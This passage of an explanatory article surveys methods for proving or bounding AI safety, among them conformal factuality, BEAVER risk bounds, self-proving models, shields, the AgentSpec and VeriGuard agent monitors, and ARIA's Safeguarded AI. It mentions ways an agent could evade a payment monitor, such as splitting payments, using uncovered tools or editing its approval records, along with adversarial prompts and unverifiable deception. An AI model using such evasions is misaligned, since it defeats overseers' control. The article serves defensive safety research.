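The calculation also assumes that future forms come from the same source as the tested ones. This assumption fails when the airline changes its policy, or when a storm leads passengers to ask new kinds of questions. The limit also doesn't protect against an attacker, who can try thousands of comments, find one that produces a refund, and use it every time.

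### Deleting doubtful claims

Tests on a sample can also help a program decide which parts of an answer to keep. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply a statistical method called conformal prediction to the claims in a language model's answers. With 99 test questions and a target of 90 per cent, it works like this:

1. The model answers the 99 questions. A program divides each answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score.
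2. People mark the false claims. For each answer, the program finds the lowest threshold that would delete all of them.
3. The program sorts the 99 thresholds and takes the 90th from the bottom.
4. In every new answer, the program deletes the claims that score below this threshold.

If a new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the threshold needed to remove every false claim from its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. It has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the program deletes every false claim. This holds for any model and any confidence scores, although poor scores make the program delete more claims.

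Mohri and Hashimoto report guarantees of 80 to 90 per cent on factual questions and mathematics problems, with most of the original output kept. The guarantee is an average over all questions, so if one question in ten is hard, every answer to a hard question could contain a false claim and the average could still be 90 per cent. An answer also counts as a success if the program has deleted everything in it.

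Deleting claims one at a time works less well for reasoning. Suppose a model writes that 8,051 is 90² − 7², and that it is therefore 83 × 97. If the program deletes the first claim and keeps the second, the remaining claim is true but unsupported. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to chains of reasoning like this.

### Adding noise to the input

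Randomised smoothing, which takes a classifier's most common label for many noisy copies of an image, gives a guarantee against an adversary who makes only small changes to the image. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives the winning label with probability p, which is more than ½. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved that the same label wins for every image within a distance

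R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The theorem holds because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap so much that no classifier can treat them very differently.

For example, if σ is 0.25, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, and p is 0.99, then R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 2/255 moves it a distance of 0.43, so the guarantee covers this change. Changing them by 8/255 moves it 1.74, which is outside the guarantee.

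The method can handle large networks because it never examines the weights. Its guarantee is only statistical because the program has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies. The noise also makes classification harder, and every decision requires many runs of the network.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) cites several related certificates for language models, which use smoothing or plain sampling and alter a prompt's tokens or embeddings. But keeping the same answer is not always right, since changing one word of a prompt can reverse its meaning.

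### Bounding the probability of a bad answer

For a single prompt, a program can bound the probability that a model's answer breaks a rule without random sampling. Wadhwa and colleagues' verifier, BEAVER, works through the model's possible answers in order of probability. One run of the model gives the probability of every possible first token. BEAVER takes the most probable beginning, runs the model again to get the probability of every possible next token, and repeats the process. When it reaches a complete answer, a separate program checks whether the answer obeys the rule.

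Suppose the complete answers found so far that obey the rule have a total probability of 0.60, and those that break it have a total of 0.25. The remaining 0.15 belongs to answers that BEAVER has not reached. The model therefore obeys the rule with a probability between 0.60 and 0.75. Further runs can only narrow this range, so a user can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that always taking the most probable beginning resolves every text above a given probability in the fewest possible runs.

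They tested BEAVER on five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights. Each task had 300 prompts, which included instructions designed to make the models misbehave, and answers could have at most 16 or 32 tokens. BEAVER called a prompt risky if it could prove that the model obeys the rule less than 90 per cent of the time, and safe if it could prove the opposite:

| Model | Insecure code: risky | Safe | Undecided | Toxic text: risky | Safe | Undecided |
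|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts for toxic text, but only 1.2 times as many for insecure code, as a method that samples answers and adds up the probabilities of the different ones it finds. That baseline is also weak for judging risk. The limit of 2,500 network runs allows about 80 answers of 32 tokens, and if most of those are toxic, an ordinary statistical estimate would show that the prompt is almost certainly risky. BEAVER's advantage is that it can show this with certainty.

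The ranges it proves are wide. For toxic text, the smallest model's lower and upper limits averaged 68.4 and 90.8 per cent. Even a "safe" prompt may lead to a violation in one answer out of ten. A sample of 10,000 answers to the same prompt could give a much tighter limit, though only with 95 per cent confidence.

BEAVER takes about two minutes per prompt for these short answers, and the time grows quickly as answers get longer. For toxic text, a learned classifier called Detoxify checked the answers, so BEAVER proves how often Detoxify would flag an answer as toxic, which may differ from how often a person would.

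Wadhwa and colleagues also applied the bounds to prompts drawn at random from a large adversarial set. They concluded with 95 per cent confidence that, for each model, at least 42 per cent of the prompts about private data were risky, meaning that the model reveals an email address from a leaked collection more than 10 per cent of the time. The paper's introduction applies the 42 per cent to all three tasks, but the detailed results support it only for private data. For toxic text, the figure for the smallest model is 14 per cent.

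For models that reason before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled pieces of reasoning and used BEAVER only to bound the probability that the answer after each one obeys the rule. In two of these models, when the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was still provably risky in 22 per cent of cases for one and 49 per cent for the other, so a person who read only the reasoning would have missed the danger.

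### Models that prove each answer

A user usually wants to know whether a particular answer is correct, and a probability does not settle that. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train a model to give an answer and then prove to a fixed program, the verifier, that the answer is correct. People write the verifier and prove that it is sound.

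In their definition, a verifier has soundness error s if, for every question and every wrong answer,

Pr(the verifier accepts the wrong answer) ≤ s

whatever the other side says to persuade it. The verifier must also be complete, meaning that some honest prover can always convince it of the right answer. A model's *verifiability* is the probability that it gives an answer and a proof that the verifier accepts, when the questions come from a stated source. If the verifiability is β, the model's answers to such questions are correct with a probability of at least β − s.

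Amit and colleagues demonstrate this on the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Paradise (2026), in *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT, uses 92 and 78 as an example. The model answers 2 and gives the numbers −11 and 13 as its proof. The verifier checks that 2 divides both 92 and 78, and that

−11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = 2

Any number that divides both 92 and 78 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 2. No common divisor can be larger than 2, so the answer is right. No proof could make the verifier accept a wrong answer, so the soundness error is zero. For example, an answer of 4 fails because 4 does not divide 78, and an answer of 1 fails because the left-hand side is always even.

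Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with 6.3 million weights on numbers up to 10,000:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Examples of answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reward for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that also show steps of the calculation | 98.6% | 96.0% |

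The verifier's guarantee covers every answer, whichever numbers the user enters and whichever model responds. The 96.0 per cent was measured only on 1,000 pairs of numbers from the same source as the training examples. On much larger numbers, the model might prove few of its answers, but a user who accepted only proved answers would still never accept a wrong one. This is an important advantage over sampling, whose guarantee no longer holds when the inputs change.

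A proof about divisors takes one message, but other claims need several messages back and forth. Suppose a prover claims that no renaming of the points would turn one diagram of points and lines into another. The verifier secretly picks one of the two diagrams and renames its points, both at random, then shows the prover the result and asks which diagram it came from. A powerful prover can always tell if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the renamed diagram could equally well have come from either, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

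Repetition works here because the verifier makes a fresh random choice each time. The trained grader that Kong and colleagues tested kept missing the same flaws, so repeated grading helped much less. In conversations of this kind, called interactive proofs, a fast verifier with a strong enough prover can check any claim that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computer would take far too long to do so.

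Each task needs its own sound verifier and, so far, its own separately trained model. Amit and colleagues note that models which write proofs for Lean fit the same definition, with Lean as the verifier. The training method is now used well beyond tasks with sound verifiers, because rewarding a model for answers that pass a check improves its performance even if the check is imperfect. Paradise observes that the verifiers in this later work have rarely been provably sound, so the resulting models lack the guarantee.

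### When the verifier has to learn

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the theory of interactive proofs treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) study neural-network verifiers that learn from labelled examples how to question a prover. These verifiers are intended for tasks where nobody can write an exact verifier, such as checking code whose requirements exist only in ordinary language.

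With ideal provers and verifiers, Hammond and Adam-Day's designs are at least as powerful as the classical ones. A verifier that questions two provers separately and compares their replies can check more kinds of claim than a verifier with one prover. But training may not produce an ideal verifier. If training minimises average error, the verifier may be right about most programs and still accept particular faulty ones every time. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore also consider minimising the error on the worst example. This is closer to soundness, but they can measure that error only on the training examples, and an attacker may find a worse one.

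*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced the kind of training that Kirchner and colleagues later used to make answers easier to check, and it linked certain equilibria to sound and complete protocols. Hammond and Adam-Day also prove that this link can fail when the prover and verifier may use a wider range of strategies, so reaching an equilibrium does not in general guarantee a sound and complete protocol.

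*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes an intermediate guarantee. Under certain assumptions, a learned verifier can reliably check any reasoning, even deliberately misleading reasoning, as long as the problems come from the same source as in training. The guarantee does not cover problems chosen by an attacker. In the strictest version, the verifier must reject a solution at its first wrong step.

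### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Sampling estimates a network's average accuracy, but if the network is small enough, its accuracy can be proved. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied 151 tiny transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent across the networks. The number of inputs grows exponentially with the length of the list, so this method soon becomes infeasible for longer lists.

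A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works. Gross and colleagues used mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network do, to find that the weights implement a simple method. The network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one. It then copies the numbers into its output in proportion to the attention they receive, so its answer is usually the largest number. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

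One of their proofs uses these facts to consider only lists with at most three different numbers, and allows for the worst in all other lists. More detailed knowledge leads to shorter proofs, but they establish less:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists of at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
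| Use more of the mechanism | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace two parts of the network with simpler approximations | About 2 million | 61.0% |

The proved figure falls because the explanation covers only the attention pattern and the copying, while the weights also contain many small values with no apparent purpose. These values seem harmless. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention that depends on a number's position, the average accuracy stayed at 99.9 per cent. But a proof has to cover the case where all the small values push the answer in the wrong direction at once. In one short proof, a cruder bound on these effects reduced the proved accuracy from 63.3 per cent to 0.0003 per cent.

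Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to using the method on larger models, because the possible errors multiply from one part to the next. These transformers have a single layer, and much larger ones would have far more unexplained values.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety, tries to avoid this obstacle by giving up proof. Suppose a calculation contains 100 small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. A proof must allow for a total error of up to 1. If nothing suggests that the errors are related, it is more reasonable to treat them as independent, and their total is then typically about 0.1. An argument that uses such presumptions is called a *heuristic argument*. It gives an estimate, which can change with new information about how the errors are related.

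Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, apply this approach to ordinary layered networks with random weights. They estimate the average output when the inputs follow a normal distribution. For the two-unit network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a short calculation gives this average without running the network. Each unit has an average output of about 0.4, so y has an average of about 0.8.

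In a deeper network, the first layer's outputs no longer follow a normal distribution, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Wu and colleagues describe each layer's outputs by their averages, how they vary together, and further numbers, called cumulants, that measure how far the outputs depart from a normal distribution. They calculate these for each layer from those of the layer before, leaving out the finer details.

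For a fixed number of layers, the best version of this method provably needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy, by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof applies to high accuracies and to networks with simpler units than ReLU. In experiments on ReLU networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

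The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a network's output exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as it takes to run 5,695 samples. A sample of that size will usually contain no examples of an event that happens once in 570,000 inputs. Their method estimated such probabilities with a typical error of less than 30 per cent. They suggest that developers could one day use such estimates to train a model to avoid a dangerous event that never occurred in the training data.

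The method is far from working on current language models. The theorem limits the average error over many random networks, so the estimate for any one network could be badly wrong. The method also ignores the structure that training gives the weights. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the small network learned slightly less efficiently than it did with ordinary sampling. They think accurate estimates for trained networks will probably require information about how training shaped the weights. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, and nobody has one for the comments passengers write to an airline.

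## Could whole AI systems be designed so that their safety is provable?

Checking a greatest common divisor takes no knowledge of the world outside the computer, but if an AI system steers a vehicle or sends payments, a proof of its safety also has to cover the effects of its outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general design for such proofs. Two of its co-authors, Tegmark and Omohundro, had already made a stronger proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023), that powerful computers and dangerous equipment should carry out only actions that come with a proof of safety.

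### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, has three parts besides the AI itself:

1. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
2. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
3. The *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

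The proofs about the ACAS Xu networks lacked the first part, a model of how the aircraft move. The AI can remain a black box because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. These are some of the steps:

| Part | Weak version | Intermediate version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
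| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Models proved to agree with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Ordinary language that an AI system interprets | Handwritten formulas for a few limited properties | A complete formal account of what people want |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automatic search for inputs that cause failures | A proved limit on the probability of failure |

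One system can mix these versions, for instance with an exact model of its sensors and a rougher one of the people around it.

### Equipment that demands a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that the receiver checks, to physical equipment. They propose *provable contracts*, secure hardware that checks whether an action obeys formal rules before a device can carry it out. A graphics processor would run only programs that come with a proof of compliance, and a DNA synthesiser would operate only when given a proof of safety. Further contracts would control who may change the rules. If someone tampered with the hardware, it would erase its cryptographic keys.

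In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make its DNA and spread it with drones. Contracts in the design software, the processors, the synthesiser and the drones would each block the attack.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems in use would generally not be neural networks. A network would discover a good method, and other AI tools would then turn that method into ordinary code that a verifier can check. They expect no loss of performance, because they think a network's advantage comes from learning a method rather than running it. This is speculative, since Gross and colleagues could not get short proofs of full accuracy even for tiny transformers they largely understood.

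Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that their approach is the only path to controllable advanced AI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorems), under which any statement true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property with no proof can be violated in some way, which a powerful hostile AI may find.

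If the axioms describe a computer completely and no proof of a safety property exists, the computer violates that property. But a failed search for a proof does not show that a violation exists, because the shortest proof may be too long to find. If the axioms leave anything open, as a description of a laboratory would, the absence of a proof means only that some structure fits the axioms and violates the property. The real laboratory may be a different structure, in which the property holds. A system may therefore be safe even though nobody can be certain of that without a proof.

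### A shield for a learning robot

The three parts already work together on small problems. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from rewards, which is risky if some actions cause damage. In 2017 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described *shielding*, in which a separate program blocks dangerous actions during and after learning. Suppose a robot moves on this grid, one square at a time:

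```
S   .   .   .
.   >   >   X
.   .   .   G
```

The robot starts at S and earns a reward at G. X is an open stairwell. The squares marked > are conveyor belts, which carry the robot one square to the right on its next turn whatever it tries to do. The map and these rules are the world model, and the specification is that the robot never reaches X. The verifier works backwards from X:

1. X is unsafe.
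2. The belt next to X is unsafe, because it carries the robot to X.
3. The other belt is unsafe, because it carries the robot to the first one.
4. From each of the other nine squares, the robot can move to another of the nine, so the calculation stops.

The shield then blocks the seven moves that lead from a safe square to an unsafe one. Only blocking steps into X would fail, because a robot already on a belt can't avoid X. With the shield, the robot never reaches X even if it chooses its moves at random, because it starts on a safe square and every permitted move ends on one. The same reasoning applies to barrier functions.

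The shield does not ensure that the robot reaches G. Without the hazards, ten five-move routes would lead there. The shield leaves only one, down the left side and along the bottom, and the robot still has to learn it. The calculation also grows quickly as robots are added, since ten robots on this grid have about 62 billion possible combinations of positions.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest requiring safety for every human behaviour in a stated set. The world model then does not have to predict where a person on the grid will go. For example, it could allow the person to step to any neighbouring square, and the shield would keep the robot away from all of those squares. In a crowded room, this might leave the robot with no permitted move.

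Standing still may be safe for this robot but not for a car on a motorway. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend a monitor that watches for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch to the backup, which is much easier than verifying a large network. The main drawback is lost performance. DARPA's *ANSR*, a programme page from the US military's research agency, warns that a system that often falls back on its backup may fail in its mission.

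### Rules for software agents

Software agents are easier to monitor than robots because a program can read exactly which tool an agent is about to use and with what values. AgentSpec, a rule language that Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun published in 2025, uses this. Each rule names an event, a condition to check and a response. A rule about payments could work like this:

```
when   the agent is about to make a payment
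check  amount > £1,000 and no approval on record
then   stop and ask the user
```

Even if the agent has misunderstood its task or is following an attacker's instructions, the payment does not go through without an approval on record.

Wang and colleagues report that their rules prevented all hazardous actions by simulated household robots and over 90 per cent of unsafe actions by agents that run code. With the rules in place, self-driving cars obeyed traffic laws in every test. The checks added only milliseconds. Results were worse when OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules. About 96 per cent of the household robot actions that these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71 per cent of the hazardous actions. In driving, they prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

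VeriGuard, which researchers at Google described in 2025, also verifies the guard. A language model turns a safety request into a specification and writes the guard, a small program that decides whether an action is allowed. A verifier tries to prove that the guard meets the specification, and the model revises the guard until the proof succeeds. The guard then checks each action the agent proposes. Because the proof covers only the guard, it remains valid if the developer changes the agent's language model. But a language model also helps write the specification, so VeriGuard may prove that the guard enforces the wrong rule.

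Even the payment rule has gaps. An agent could make ten payments of £999, or use a second payment tool that the rule does not cover. If it can edit the approval records, it could approve its own payment. A developer can close these gaps by limiting the daily total, covering every tool and protecting the records, because the monitor can observe all of these events.

A rule that the agent must never deceive the user is much harder to write. Deceiving someone usually means trying to make them believe something you don't believe yourself. The monitor can read the message "Your refund is on its way", but the words could be true, an honest mistake or a lie. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a rule about what an AI system "believes" requires a reliable way to extract its beliefs, which is difficult for black-box models. Tegmark and Omohundro nevertheless include "never lies" among the requirements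 a developer should impose and prove, but they don't formally define it.

A developer could substitute a narrower rule, such as requiring every statement about a refund to match the company's records. The agent could still mislead people by making true statements or leaving something out. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitutes tend to fail when a capable system optimises for them.

### What two research programmes have produced

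Dalrymple led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to build guaranteed safe AI that began in 2024 at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan was to use advanced AI in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, with a "gatekeeper" to ensure that it met mathematical safety guarantees. Success was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine research teams would work on the applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

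ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning because frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also cancelled the second round of funding for applications in the physical world because the pace of progress had disproved its hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available.

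Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, set out a new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that help AI agents produce formal models and proofs, and applies them first to cybersecurity. ARIA lists 22 theory projects meant to produce a common mathematical language for world models, specifications and proofs.

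ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure, including software that contains AI agents. A further call offers each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA says a separate team will attack each verified system to look for weaknesses.

The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its documents do not yet report a working system with the kind of guarantee promised in the first plan. One of the original teams has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA says it changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks. The change leaves guarantees for physical systems largely untested but, given these reasons, is not evidence that they are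 impossible.

The evidence for verified components is better. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme in which components such as the seL4 operating-system core withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

DARPA's newer programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), aims to make the learned component itself more dependable. In its call for proposals, DARPA (2022) argued that systems based on symbolic reasoning can be assured but cope badly with uncertainty, while machine learning lacks transparency and robustness. ANSR combines the two. Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Names Teams to Undertake Artificial Intelligence Assurance Projects* reports that four teams are taking part in three phases. In DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), the programme's manager describes trust as confidence that a system can perform an "underspecified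 task", the hardest sort of task to verify. DARPA's programme page describes ANSR's aims but gives no results.

### Does the proof apply to the real world?

Sceptics object that a proof can only be about a model of a system. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof ruled out certain faults in the code, but it did not cover the landing or a defective transistor in the computer. By one estimate, perfect software would remove only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

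Dalrymple and colleagues agree that their guarantees depend on the world model, and they want the verifier to take its uncertainty into account. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The system then stays safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.0001, this is about 90 per cent for 1,000 steps but less than 0.01 per cent for 100,000. Such guarantees are therefore most useful over short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. But ε has to come from observation, so the result depends partly on measurement.

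Omohundro compares the approach to building bridges. Engineers have reliable rules for safe bridges, and a proof assistant could confirm that an AI system's bridge design follows them. This would be useful, but people trust the rules because bridges built to them have stood up, and the proof would only extend that trust to a new design.

Much of this dispute is over what "guarantee" means. The sceptics take it to mean that failure is impossible, and Tegmark and Omohundro encourage that reading when they write that an AI "can't do what is provably impossible". Dalrymple and colleagues also use the word for an upper limit on the probability of failure according to a stated model. They point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

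The objection about missing rules is that provable safety isn't feasible, because biology and society have no complete set of symbolic rules from which a verifier could work out what a new virus or a misleading message will do. In 2022 researchers could simulate 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, while a human body has around 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says that requiring DNA synthesisers to prove their products safe for humans means asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

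Defenders of the proposals reply that a synthesiser could do something simpler. Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A program could enforce this by comparing each order with a list. This looks feasible, but a list would not necessarily stop the newly designed virus in Tegmark and Omohundro's example. Dalrymple and colleagues also imagine an AI system that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a limit, but the sceptics' objection applies fully to that proposal.

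Omohundro points out that physics already has accurate laws for everything in ordinary experience. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier objection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. To address this, Dalrymple and colleagues would also require the system to stay within conditions where current theories are known to be accurate. The more serious difficulty is calculating what the laws imply for a living body.

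Even with exact laws of physics and unlimited computing power, a verifier would need to know the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Collecting such data is slow. In 2024 researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

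Omohundro replies that a proof may not need detailed data or a simulation. His example is a weight on a spring without friction. If m is its mass, v its speed, x its distance from the resting point and k the stiffness of the spring, then the energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight moves. An upper limit on the starting energy is enough to prove this, without knowing where the weight started. But nobody has found a comparable quantity for an immune system or an election.

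He also argues that engineers can avoid many hard cases by designing systems to be verifiable, just as programmers can avoid Rice's theorem by writing programs that are easy to prove correct. This is a good answer for locks, controllers and payment systems, but not for the people and ecosystems they affect, because nobody designed those. Other software can also be a problem. To prove that an agent's ordinary requests will never trigger an undiscovered fault in somebody else's database, a verifier would need an accurate model of that database.

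Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models. However, an attacker only needs to predict the effects of one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose.

The sceptics also doubted that AI would become good enough at formal verification before it became dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested training a system only on mathematics and computer science, so that it could write proofs without knowing much about the world. Instead, general-purpose models learned to write long proofs. This made proofs easier to produce, but the models that write them also know a lot about the world, which the proposal was meant to avoid. World models and specifications remain much harder to check than proofs.

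### Would verified tools make other safety work unnecessary?

Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several, but objects to claims that it could replace safety work on general AI systems. He doubts that ordinary verified programs can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. As long as people use learned systems for those tasks, somebody has to deal with their risks.

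Tegmark and Omohundro would disagree, since they expect AI to convert what networks have learned into ordinary code. So far the evidence on feasibility favours Hatfield-Dodds, because nobody has turned a large language model into a program that a verifier can check.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that an AI tool soon becomes an agent. A user only needs a short loop that asks the tool which action would be best, carries out the answer, and repeats.

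Omohundro replies that the surrounding infrastructure should refuse any request that comes without a proof of safety. The loop would then be harmless, because each action would still have to pass the check. For the payment rule, this works if every route to the money goes through the monitor. For AI in general, it works only if all the equipment that could do serious harm enforces the rules. Omohundro admits that an AI hidden outside the verified infrastructure could be a huge problem, and expects the period before such infrastructure is complete to be the most dangerous. Given Ammann's doubts about agreement on gatekeepers, that period may last longer.

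Hatfield-Dodds disagrees less with Dalrymple and colleagues, who also recommend combining formal guarantees with testing and other methods. He thinks a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather analyse specific threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a formal model worth the effort because regulators and the public can examine its assumptions. Neither side claims that a proof would make alignment research unnecessary. Ammann's plan likewise lists as an open question how much its approach depends on the AI agents that write the proofs being aligned and reliable.
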